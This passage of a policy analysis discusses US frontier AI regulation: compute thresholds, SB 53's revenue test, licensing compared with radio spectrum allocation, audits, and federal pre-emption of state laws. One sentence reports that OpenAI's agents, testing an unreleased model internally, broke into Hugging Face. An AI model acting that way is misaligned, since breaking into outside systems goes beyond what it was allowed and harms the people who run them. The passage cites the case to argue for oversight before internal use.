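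In the median forecast, the number of models covered by a threshold of 10^26 lags about two years behind the number covered by 10^25. The higher threshold covers 24 models in 2026, 47 in 2027 and 81 in 2028, while the lower one covers 23 in 2024, 45 in 2025 and 77 in 2026. A regulator that can handle only about 45 models would be overwhelmed after 2025 with the lower threshold and after 2027 with the higher one. A legislature that prefers 10^26 because it will cover fewer models is therefore delaying wider coverage more than it is permanently narrowing the law.

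### Should the number go up or down?

Legislators who start with a threshold of 10^25 would have to raise it to about 10^26 after two years to keep the number of covered models roughly constant. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, they would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10^24 in that time to keep covering models with the same capabilities. People who agree on 10^25 today could therefore want thresholds that differ by a factor of about 90 in two years.

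The AI Act leaves room for both lowering and raising the compute threshold. Under the Act, the European Commission is to take account of better algorithms, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But Heim and Koessler read the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as referring to whichever models are the most advanced at the time, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve.

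A regulator could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest, with no clear upward trend. That would suit a regulator with a fixed staff.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would be less suitable if large models are dangerous in themselves. When the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations, a model trained with 10^26 is covered. If a rival then trains one with 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the smaller model is no longer covered, although it is no safer than before. Developers would also find it harder to plan, because their duties would depend on what their rivals did. Kumar and Manning's version reduces this problem by fixing the threshold for three months at a time, but a large training run can take longer than that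 to plan.

SB 53 requires California's reviewers to consider how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how simple the test is, whether outsiders can verify it, and what thresholds are used elsewhere. These are good criteria for a common rule, and they favour a fixed number over a moving one. But the statute also requires the reviewers to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of AI development, and a fixed number will eventually fail to do that.

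### What does it cost to be above the line?

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of compute for training runs at the 10^25 and 10^26 operation thresholds, using 2024 prices. An H100 chip running at 40 percent efficiency performs about 2.9 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours, which cost about $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. Clark wrote that very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a training run, while many had spent more than $10 million, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate more companies than it expected.

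These figures are the cost of training a model, not of complying with the law. They suggest that a developer who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations can afford some paperwork, but they don't show how much the paperwork costs.

For large developers, the extra cost of publishing information may be small. Bommasani and colleagues say that companies already produce much of it for their own use. California's legislature also found that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 lets developers include the required information in documents they publish anyway. A newcomer that has never written a safety framework would have to start from scratch. The same duty could therefore cost a small developer more money, as well as a larger share of its budget. But this is an inference from how companies work, and a legislature would need to know what developers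 actually spend to set the number by weighing costs against risks.

The developers above a fixed compute threshold will also become less wealthy on average. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continues, the training run that cost $10.4 million in 2024 will cost about $5.2 million in 2026 and $2.6 million in 2028. A threshold that exempts small companies when a legislature adopts it may soon cover them.

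### What a revenue test changes

California deals with small companies separately. Under SB 53, every developer of a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but only those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are large frontier developers. Their duties differ as follows:

| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
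|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Write, follow and publish a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |

The compute test roughly measures danger, and the revenue test roughly measures how much work a developer can afford. Because the tests are separate, legislators could lower the compute threshold for safety reasons without imposing the full set of duties on every start-up.

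Bommasani and colleagues warn against general tests of a company's size. Small companies can build influential and risky models, and a size test can also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California avoids catching those huge companies by requiring developers to meet the compute test first, so a supermarket chain with $10 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. But the size test can still exempt small companies with risky models. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and not have to write a safety framework. If its revenue reached $600 million the following year, it would have to write one the year after, even if the model was no more dangerous.

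The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute test already does this, since a company behind the frontier is unlikely to train a model above 10^26. The revenue test also relieves small companies at the frontier. There is less reason to relieve them if they can spend $100 million on a training run, although the reason will become stronger as compute gets cheaper.

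SB 1047 would have covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. In 2024, these two tests were almost the same, since 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. But once compute cost half as much, a developer could use nearly 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. As compute prices fell, the cost test would have raised the effective threshold every year without a vote, whether or not the models below it were safe.

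A revenue test can make a threshold acceptable to small developers that would otherwise prefer no rule, and this may have helped SB 53 serve as what Newsom called a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The test also leaves the public less protected from models that small developers build. The legislature acknowledged that such models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need another law. In the meantime, California's reviewers could recommend counting the money a developer has raised from investors as well as its revenue, since their task under the statute is to keep the extra duties on "well-resourced" developers.

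## Whether the argument reaches licensing

Under SB 53, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can release the model after publishing the required information. Under a licensing regime, the developer would have to apply to an authority and wait for permission. Officials would use their judgment to decide whether to grant it, whereas anyone who knows the size of a training run can tell whether it exceeds 10^26 operations. Officials could also exclude a developer altogether by refusing a licence. Licensing can therefore easily leave someone worse off than having no common rule, as it did the small developer in the earlier example.

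Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, contrast licensing with registration, which is more like ticking a box. Registration lets the government know who is doing what, so that it can respond if something goes wrong. But a scheme called registration can really be licensing. American companies have to "register" a pesticide, for example, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs its costs and benefits before approving it.

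### What problem would a licence solve?

Governments usually license an activity to keep its quality above a minimum, as with surgery, or to ration something scarce. AI licensing proposals are mostly about quality, and part of the case for a common quality standard is a coordination argument.

Suppose ten hospitals are considering the same AI model, and each would spend $1 million on testing it. A single $3 million test that all ten trusted would save them $7 million. The saving would be the same whether the pass mark was 90 or 95 percent, as long as the hospitals accepted the result. They don't need a licensing regime to get this benefit, because a hospital that wants a certified model can refuse to buy an uncertified one.

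Preventing harm to other people is a different purpose. If a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, a hospital's refusal to buy it would not protect the weapon's victims. Someone has to stop the developer from releasing it. This would be true even if there were only one AI developer and nobody needed a common test.

The two purposes overlap when developers will take precautions only if their rivals do. In an assurance game, each developer needs proof that the others are taking precautions, and in a prisoner's dilemma, each needs to face a penalty for not taking them. A licence could provide both, but inspections could provide the proof and fines the penalty without requiring developers to get permission first.

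### How the United States gave out radio licences

The need for coordination is much stronger in radio. Two stations that use the same frequency in the same town will drown each other out. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the Secretary of Commerce could not make stations keep to their assigned frequencies, and almost 200 new stations went on the air within months, using whatever frequencies they liked. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which made it illegal to broadcast without a licence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over the licensing in 1934.

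Interference is a good reason to forbid unlicensed broadcasting. But if two companies want the only free channel in a town, interference is an equally good reason to refuse either one, so it doesn't settle which should get the license. The FCC has tried three ways of choosing between applicants.

For decades the FCC held comparative hearings, in which rival applicants argued about who would serve the public better. From 1965, one of its criteria favored applicants whose owners would run the station themselves. A federal appeals court struck down this preference as arbitrary in 1993 because, after 28 years, the FCC still had no evidence that it produced the claimed benefits.

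The economist Ronald Coase attacked the whole licensing system in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). The Supreme Court had argued in 1943 that there were not enough frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government had to choose among the applicants. Coase replied that nearly everything people use is scarce, including land and labour, and that it usually goes to whoever will pay the most for it. He thought the chaos of the 1920s came from a lack of property rights in frequencies, and that the government could define those rights, sell them, and let their owners trade them.

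Suppose a channel is worth $5 million to station A and $8 million to station B. If the FCC gives A the licence and allows trading, B can offer $6 million for it and both will gain. B ends up with the channel whichever station the FCC picks, provided that the two can bargain easily. The FCC's choice still matters to A, which gets $6 million for a licence it received for nothing.

Something very like this happened in the 1980s, when the FCC used lotteries to assign many of the licences for mobile phone networks. Congress had authorised the lotteries in 1981. The FCC received close to 400,000 applications, many from people who had no intention of running a network. In *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994), the economist John McMillan describes a group of dentists who won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million.

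Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The FCC held the first in July 1994 and sold ten national paging licences for $617 million, which went to the public instead of to lucky applicants. Auctions have problems too. In 1996 NextWave bid about $4.7 billion for licences that the FCC had reserved for smaller businesses. It went bankrupt two years later, and the dispute over its licences lasted until the Supreme Court ruled in 2003.

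The need to avoid interference was the same under all three methods, but each favoured different applicants: those who impressed officials, those who were lucky, and those who could pay. Anyone who defends one of these methods has to explain why it is a good way to choose.

The argument for licensing is weaker for AI in one respect, because AI models don't interfere with each other as radio stations do. Ten developers can release models on the same day and all the models will work. Frontier licences would become scarce only if a government capped the number of large training runs, for instance to slow AI down. If it allowed three runs a year and five developers applied, it would have to choose among them, as the FCC has to choose among applicants for a radio frequency.

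Coase's solution also works less well for AI. Station B can pay station A to give up a channel, but the possible victims of a dangerous model are too numerous to bargain with its developer, and most won't know they are at risk. An auction would award the right to do a training run to the highest bidder, but a high bid is no evidence that the run is safe.

### AI licences, proposed and real

Proposals to license frontier AI attracted the most attention in 2023. That May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, suggested that developers might need a licence to widely deploy a model that could seriously threaten public safety. The paper also considered licences for training, because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

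Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted an independent body to license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted to license only dominant platforms, measured by users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a test of dominance could miss the company that matters most.

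*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how licensing could develop gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval to train and to release a model. Governments could enforce this by denying advanced chips to companies that refused.

China already requires something close to a licence. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials call this a filing, but in practice a company needs their acceptance before it can launch. The agency had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

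A 2024 technical document sets out tests for these services. At least 90 percent of a service's sampled answers must be acceptable, and the service must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. Unacceptable content includes the promotion of violence and incitement to subvert state power. Chinese developers may well benefit from having one test that every provider must pass, but the test would be just as useful without the political censorship.

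The United States licenses some uses of AI but not frontier models. Guha and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

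The government can stop a model even without a licensing regime. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, and that access resumed on 1 July. Anthropic has since proposed a bill that would leave such decisions to a judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the draft, a court could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of a disaster, defined as damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

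Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, comes closest to a licence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release and would generally have to follow its recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause the development of models above 10^25 operations until a new department had enough staff and had written safety rules.

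One way to compare these proposals is to ask what happens if the government does nothing:

| Proposal | What the government could do | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment licence (Anderljung and colleagues) | Approve or refuse release | The developer can't release the model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Staff a department and write safety rules | The pause continues |
| American AI Security Act | Review a model for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer can release the model after the deadline |
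| FRONTIER Act | Suspend a model in an emergency | The developer can carry on |
| Anthropic's draft | Ask a judge to suspend a model | The developer can carry on |

The difference matters most when an agency is short of staff. Under a licence, a backlog of applications would amount to a temporary ban, whereas under the American AI Security Act, developers could release models without a completed review. The need for a common rule isn't a reason to prefer either default, because both apply to every developer.

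None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but President Trump could still veto a bill.

### The case for review in advance

After an explosion at a chemical plant, the company or its insurer can pay the victims. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability, insurance and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe that kills most of the people who would be owed money. If AI could cause one, the government has to act beforehand.

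This is a good reason to act beforehand, but it supports a licence only if reviewers can recognise a dangerous model. In a simplified example, each review costs $20 million in delays, and one model in 1,000 would cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is then $100 million per model. Reviewers who catch half of the dangerous models prevent $50 million of it, so the reviews are worthwhile. Reviewers who catch only a tenth prevent $10 million, which is less than the review costs. A much larger disaster would make even poor reviews worthwhile, unless they gave people false confidence.

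Guha and colleagues doubt that officials can write good tests for general-purpose models. A crash test works because engineers know roughly how cars crash, but a developer may not know what people will use its model for. Developers also update their models often, and an update can change a model's behaviour, so officials would have to decide which updates need a new licence.

They also question whether AI models are the right thing to license. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory and materials, which governments could control more tightly. Their 2023 finding that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as a chatbot is out of date, since some companies now can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices. But licensing laboratories might still prevent more harm than licensing models.

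The timing of a review matters too. OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face, so requiring a licence to release models would not have stopped them. People who worry about such incidents therefore have a reason to want review before training or internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident, has the same gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

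### Who gets in, and who decides

Licensing can keep newcomers out. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.141 billion. They warn that only large companies may be able to afford an AI licence. Fewer developers could mean higher prices and fewer outsiders looking for flaws.

Belfield replies that few companies can afford a frontier training run anyway, and that the paperwork would cost very little compared with the run. He expected regulators to deal with only five to ten of the biggest companies. His reply assumes that progress will still require vast amounts of compute, but Guha and colleagues note that small models keep catching up with larger ones. Also, if Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, 81 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, so a licence tied to that threshold would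 affect more than a handful of projects.

Legislators could exempt small companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a rich start-up with few customers, which California's revenue test does not cover.

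Established companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. When Altman asked for licences in 2023, OpenAI was better placed than almost anyone to get one. This is a reason to examine licence criteria closely, but companies can influence lighter rules just as easily. They also don't always want stricter rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. A company that wanted the government to shut out its rivals would probably have asked for a broader power to block models.

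A third objection is that officials may not know enough to decide. Governments struggle to hire technical experts, and Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that setting up an agency and its criteria could take months or years. Review can be slow even for an experienced agency. The FDA's median drug review time was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, though researchers suspect the agency saved time partly by accepting weaker evidence.

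The usual reply is that regulators can learn. The FDA has begun to approve some future updates to a device in advance, so that its maker needn't apply again each time. Guha and colleagues suggest that governments could first try a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under supervision. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain, which would work from principles instead of detailed rules. Principles would help it keep up with the technology, but they would also give officials more discretion and make their decisions harder for developers to predict.

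### Registration, disclosure and audit

A government may be able to get much of what it wants from a licence without forbidding anything. Guha and colleagues compare licensing with three other kinds of rule, and find problems with all of them:

| Rule | What it could provide | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A list of who is building what | The criteria may not track risk, and developers may evade them |
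| Disclosure | Information that buyers and the public can compare | Some information is impossible to collect, and officials may be unable to check the rest |
| Audit | An outsider's check on a developer's claims | Auditors lack agreed criteria, may not be independent, and are expensive |

Registration would be enough if governments only needed to know whom to call in an emergency. Disclosure in a common format would help the ten hospitals compare models, although they would have to trust what developers wrote.

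Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that disclosure can't establish trust by itself, because companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. They want independent experts to audit a company's models, security and decision-making, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. This would also reduce the need for expertise within government.

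Such audits could provide the proof that developers in an assurance game need. But Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance, and the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Today's audits may therefore not reassure a developer that suspects a rival of secretly racing ahead. They may also not be enough for officials reviewing a licence application, who would likewise need to know whether the company was hiding something.

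Auditors can report a danger but can't stop a developer from ignoring them. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would therefore combine outside evaluation with a power to suspend models. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Most developers could still go ahead without permission, so more of them could accept this arrangement than would accept a licence. It would fail if a model caused harm before anyone noticed the danger or could get a court order.

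### What a licence needs besides coordination

To justify licensing by the need for a common rule, advocates have to show that some models could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, and that stopping the developer afterwards would be too late. They also have to show that reviewers could identify enough of those models in advance, and that audits backed by an emergency power would miss too many of them. Finally, the harm prevented has to outweigh the delays and the exclusion of developers whose models were safe.

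These are claims about AI and about what people owe each other. If they are true, the government would have good reason to require a licence even from a developer with no rivals. Coordination would matter for details such as a common application form or a test that several agencies accept. It could also make developers more willing to accept licensing, since each would know that its competitors had to pass the same review. But officials would still need a separate reason for every model they refused.

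## One rule for many jurisdictions

A developer that satisfies officials in one state may still have to satisfy officials in another. American technology companies call this a patchwork and want Congress to replace it with a single set of rules. Congress can do this through pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. The companies are also making a coordination argument, but about legislatures rather than developers.

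### What uniformity saves

Laws can differ without conflicting. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and starting in January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours. A developer can obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours.

Two laws that conflict are worse, because a company cannot comply with both. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. Schruers also fears that states will define AI products differently, which would leave companies unsure which laws cover them.

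One rulebook could remove such conflicts and save companies from doing the same work several times. But the saving is easy to exaggerate. Here is a fictional developer's yearly cost under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Five strict state laws, all different | $5 million |
| One equally strict national law | $2 million |
| One lax national law | $0.5 million |
| No duties at all | $0 |

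Moving from five laws to one equally strict law saves $3 million, which is the gain from uniformity. Any further saving comes from having fewer duties. If the developer says the patchwork costs it $5 million, that figure includes $2 million it would also have to spend under a single strict law.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that pre-emption would save about $600 billion through 2035. This is a saving for the federal government, not for the companies that have to comply, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If companies would adopt AI faster because they had fewer duties, and not because the duties were the same in every state, a strict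 national law would not bring in the same revenue.

Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The count doesn't show how many of these laws impose different duties on the same company. It would be more useful to compare what companies spend complying with several different laws and what they spend complying with equally strict laws that match.

### An empty rule is uniform too

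In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would not have created federal safety duties to replace the state laws. Its supporters nevertheless relied on the patchwork argument. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* reprinted a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity that a patchwork of state laws would crush startups.

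If no state may regulate AI, all fifty have the same rule. The proposed moratorium on state AI regulation would therefore have ended the patchwork of state laws as completely as a strict national law would. Someone who wants a single rulebook only because fifty are confusing has no reason to prefer one over the other.

Whether an empty rule is enough depends on why people want a common rule. It would satisfy a company that only wants to avoid conflicting duties, but the ten hospitals that wanted a single test they could all trust would still have no test.

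The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

### The dispute after the moratorium

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) took a softer approach that month. It advised against sending federal AI money to states with burdensome AI rules, but said the government shouldn't interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". California enacted SB 53 in September. In November, congressional Republicans tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill (Institute for Law & AI, *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, 2025), but failed again.

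President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president can't eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, later in December 2025.

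The administration's pressure may still have had some effect. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, and the state rewrote the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI law, SB 5, although CCIA had asked the governor to veto it.

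In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The request covers which standard to adopt as well as whether to have one, since a national standard could just as easily be demanding. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* notes that the White House would still let states enforce generally applicable child-protection laws.

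Industry was making its own proposals by June. OpenAI published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Their reasons for it included greater uniformity, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

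The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it included replacements for those laws, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states still opposed the three-year block and warned that the technology industry would use it in court against state measures.

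Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, co-sponsor Scott Peters praised its uniform standards as an alternative to fifty different state laws. The bill, which Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, decide what AI their own agencies buy, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. A court might read "new" as exempting laws already in force, but according to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

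In place of those state duties, every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Larger developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. States could no longer write these duties themselves, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers that broke the rules.

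The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than California's law for some companies and laxer for others. The bill defines a large developer mainly by its spending on AI, while California's law uses revenue. A company with $600 million in revenue last year that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would have to write a safety framework in California but not under the bill. The bill would require one from a start-up that had spent $1.2 billion over those three years but earned only $60 million, while California would not. The bill would also let a federal official raise the spending threshold. Companies that fell below the new threshold would no longer have to write a framework, and no state could require one.

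On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the safeguards, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord is not a law, so it does not displace any state law.

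Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify one way to test models. Two companies could both honour it while using auditors who would reach different conclusions about the same model. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, so they have put off choosing which ones to adopt.

Trahan changed her position on pre-emption in November. Her revised plan for the FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the plan would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models. Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December, and Trahan had not released the full text. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

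These are the main proposals, with what each would have put in place of state law:

| Proposal | State law affected | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | AI regulation, for ten years | None |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | None directly, but states risk lawsuits and lost funds | None |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Laws that conflict with a national standard, with exceptions | A light standard for Congress to write |
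| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws on AI development, for three years | Federal transparency, reporting and verification duties |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' duties in three areas | Federal duties in the same areas |
| White House accord (September 2026) | None | Voluntary controls and audits |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Weaker laws only | A federal minimum |

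People defended several of these with the same complaint about fifty sets of rules, although the replacements range from nothing to yearly audits.

### Copying the first state

States can also reduce the patchwork themselves by copying each other. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to California's law:

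| | RAISE as first passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the full duties | Those that spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden as such | Not forbidden as such |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases | 72 hours |
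| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Coordination is a reason to adopt a specific standard when an existing law already uses it. Before any state had defined a large developer, the need for a common definition supported a spending test and a revenue test equally. Once California had chosen revenue, New York could spare developers a second set of calculations only by choosing revenue too.

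But this reason is strong only for some parts of a law, such as definitions and the contents of a safety framework, where matching rules let one document serve both states. It is a weak reason to drop the ban on releasing dangerous models, because a developer could have followed the stricter rule in both states without a second compliance system. New York may have had other good reasons to drop the ban, such as the vagueness of "unreasonable risk", but matching California doesn't explain much of the change. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline, so it evidently didn't think the two laws had to be identical.

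A state should weigh the savings from matching another state's law against the harm its own rule would prevent. Suppose an extra safety duty in New York would cost each of ten developers $50,000 a year because it differs from California's law. Matching California would then save $500,000 a year. New York should keep the duty if it prevents $2 million of expected harm a year, but drop it if it prevents only $100,000.

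The White House's opposition to a Utah bill suggests that objections to state laws aren't always about their differences. HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, resembled California's law. It would have covered models above 10^26 operations, put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million, and given developers 15 days to report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill died in the state Senate.

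If differences between states' rules were the only problem, HB 286 should have been one of the least objectionable bills, because it was so close to California's. It did add some duties, including a child protection plan for popular chatbots, and developers would have had to report to another office. But "unfixable" would be an odd description of the bill if its only fault were that a few clauses didn't match another state's.

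#### If the first law was a poor one

Copying another state's law is riskier if that state chose badly. California's SB 53 was a compromise reached after the governor vetoed SB 1047, so a state that copies it is partly copying what one governor was willing to sign.

Suppose New York could write a law worth 6 to its residents, while California's law is worth only 2 to them, and matching California is worth another 3. New York should write its own law, since 6 is more than 5. Now suppose Illinois faces the same choice after ten states have copied California, so that matching them all is worth 5. Illinois should copy the worse law, because 2 + 5 is more than 6, and the next state will have even more reason to do so.

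Approval by eleven states is little evidence that the law is good if most of them copied it to avoid being different. California was the only state that had to judge it without that pressure.

This is a good argument for a national law, because Congress can move every state to the better rule at once. It is also an argument against having Congress simply codify what the states have done, as it would under OpenAI's "reverse federalism." That approach would spare developers from learning new rules, but it could extend the first state's mistakes to the whole country.

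### Minimums, recognition and the strictest rule

A single national rule isn't the only way to deal with differences. Suppose state A wants developers to report incidents within 15 days, state B within 7, and state C within 3. Here is what a developer based in state A would have to do under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Deadline in A | Deadline in B | Deadline in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform national rule of 15 days | 15 | 15 | 15 |
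| National minimum of 7 days, which states may exceed | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Mutual recognition | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The developer follows the strictest rule everywhere | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Congress could also have set the uniform rule at 3 days. That would have produced the same deadlines as in the last row and ended the patchwork just as well as 15 days would.

Trahan now proposes a national minimum, often called a floor, and Amodei wants one too. It would raise standards in states with weaker rules and leave stricter state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast asks whether industry would then face the same patchwork as now. The patchwork could shrink, because states that only wanted some protection could stop writing their own laws. If 40 states were content with the federal minimum, developers would face at most 11 sets of rules instead of 50.

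Courts may struggle to decide which state laws exceed the federal minimum. A reporting deadline of 3 days is plainly stricter than one of 7. But suppose federal law requires a yearly audit by someone with full access to the company's records, and a state requires two audits a year with less access. Either could be more protective, depending on what the auditors need to see.

Butler thinks Congress should find the strongest protections in state law and match them in a national law. Courts could then resolve any remaining direct conflicts. This would give companies much of the uniformity they want, since a state has less reason to go further when the federal rule is already as strict as its own. Schruers says his objective is a harmonised national approach, not pre-emption "for its own sake". If so, he should find Butler's proposal attractive, unless he also objects to its strictness.

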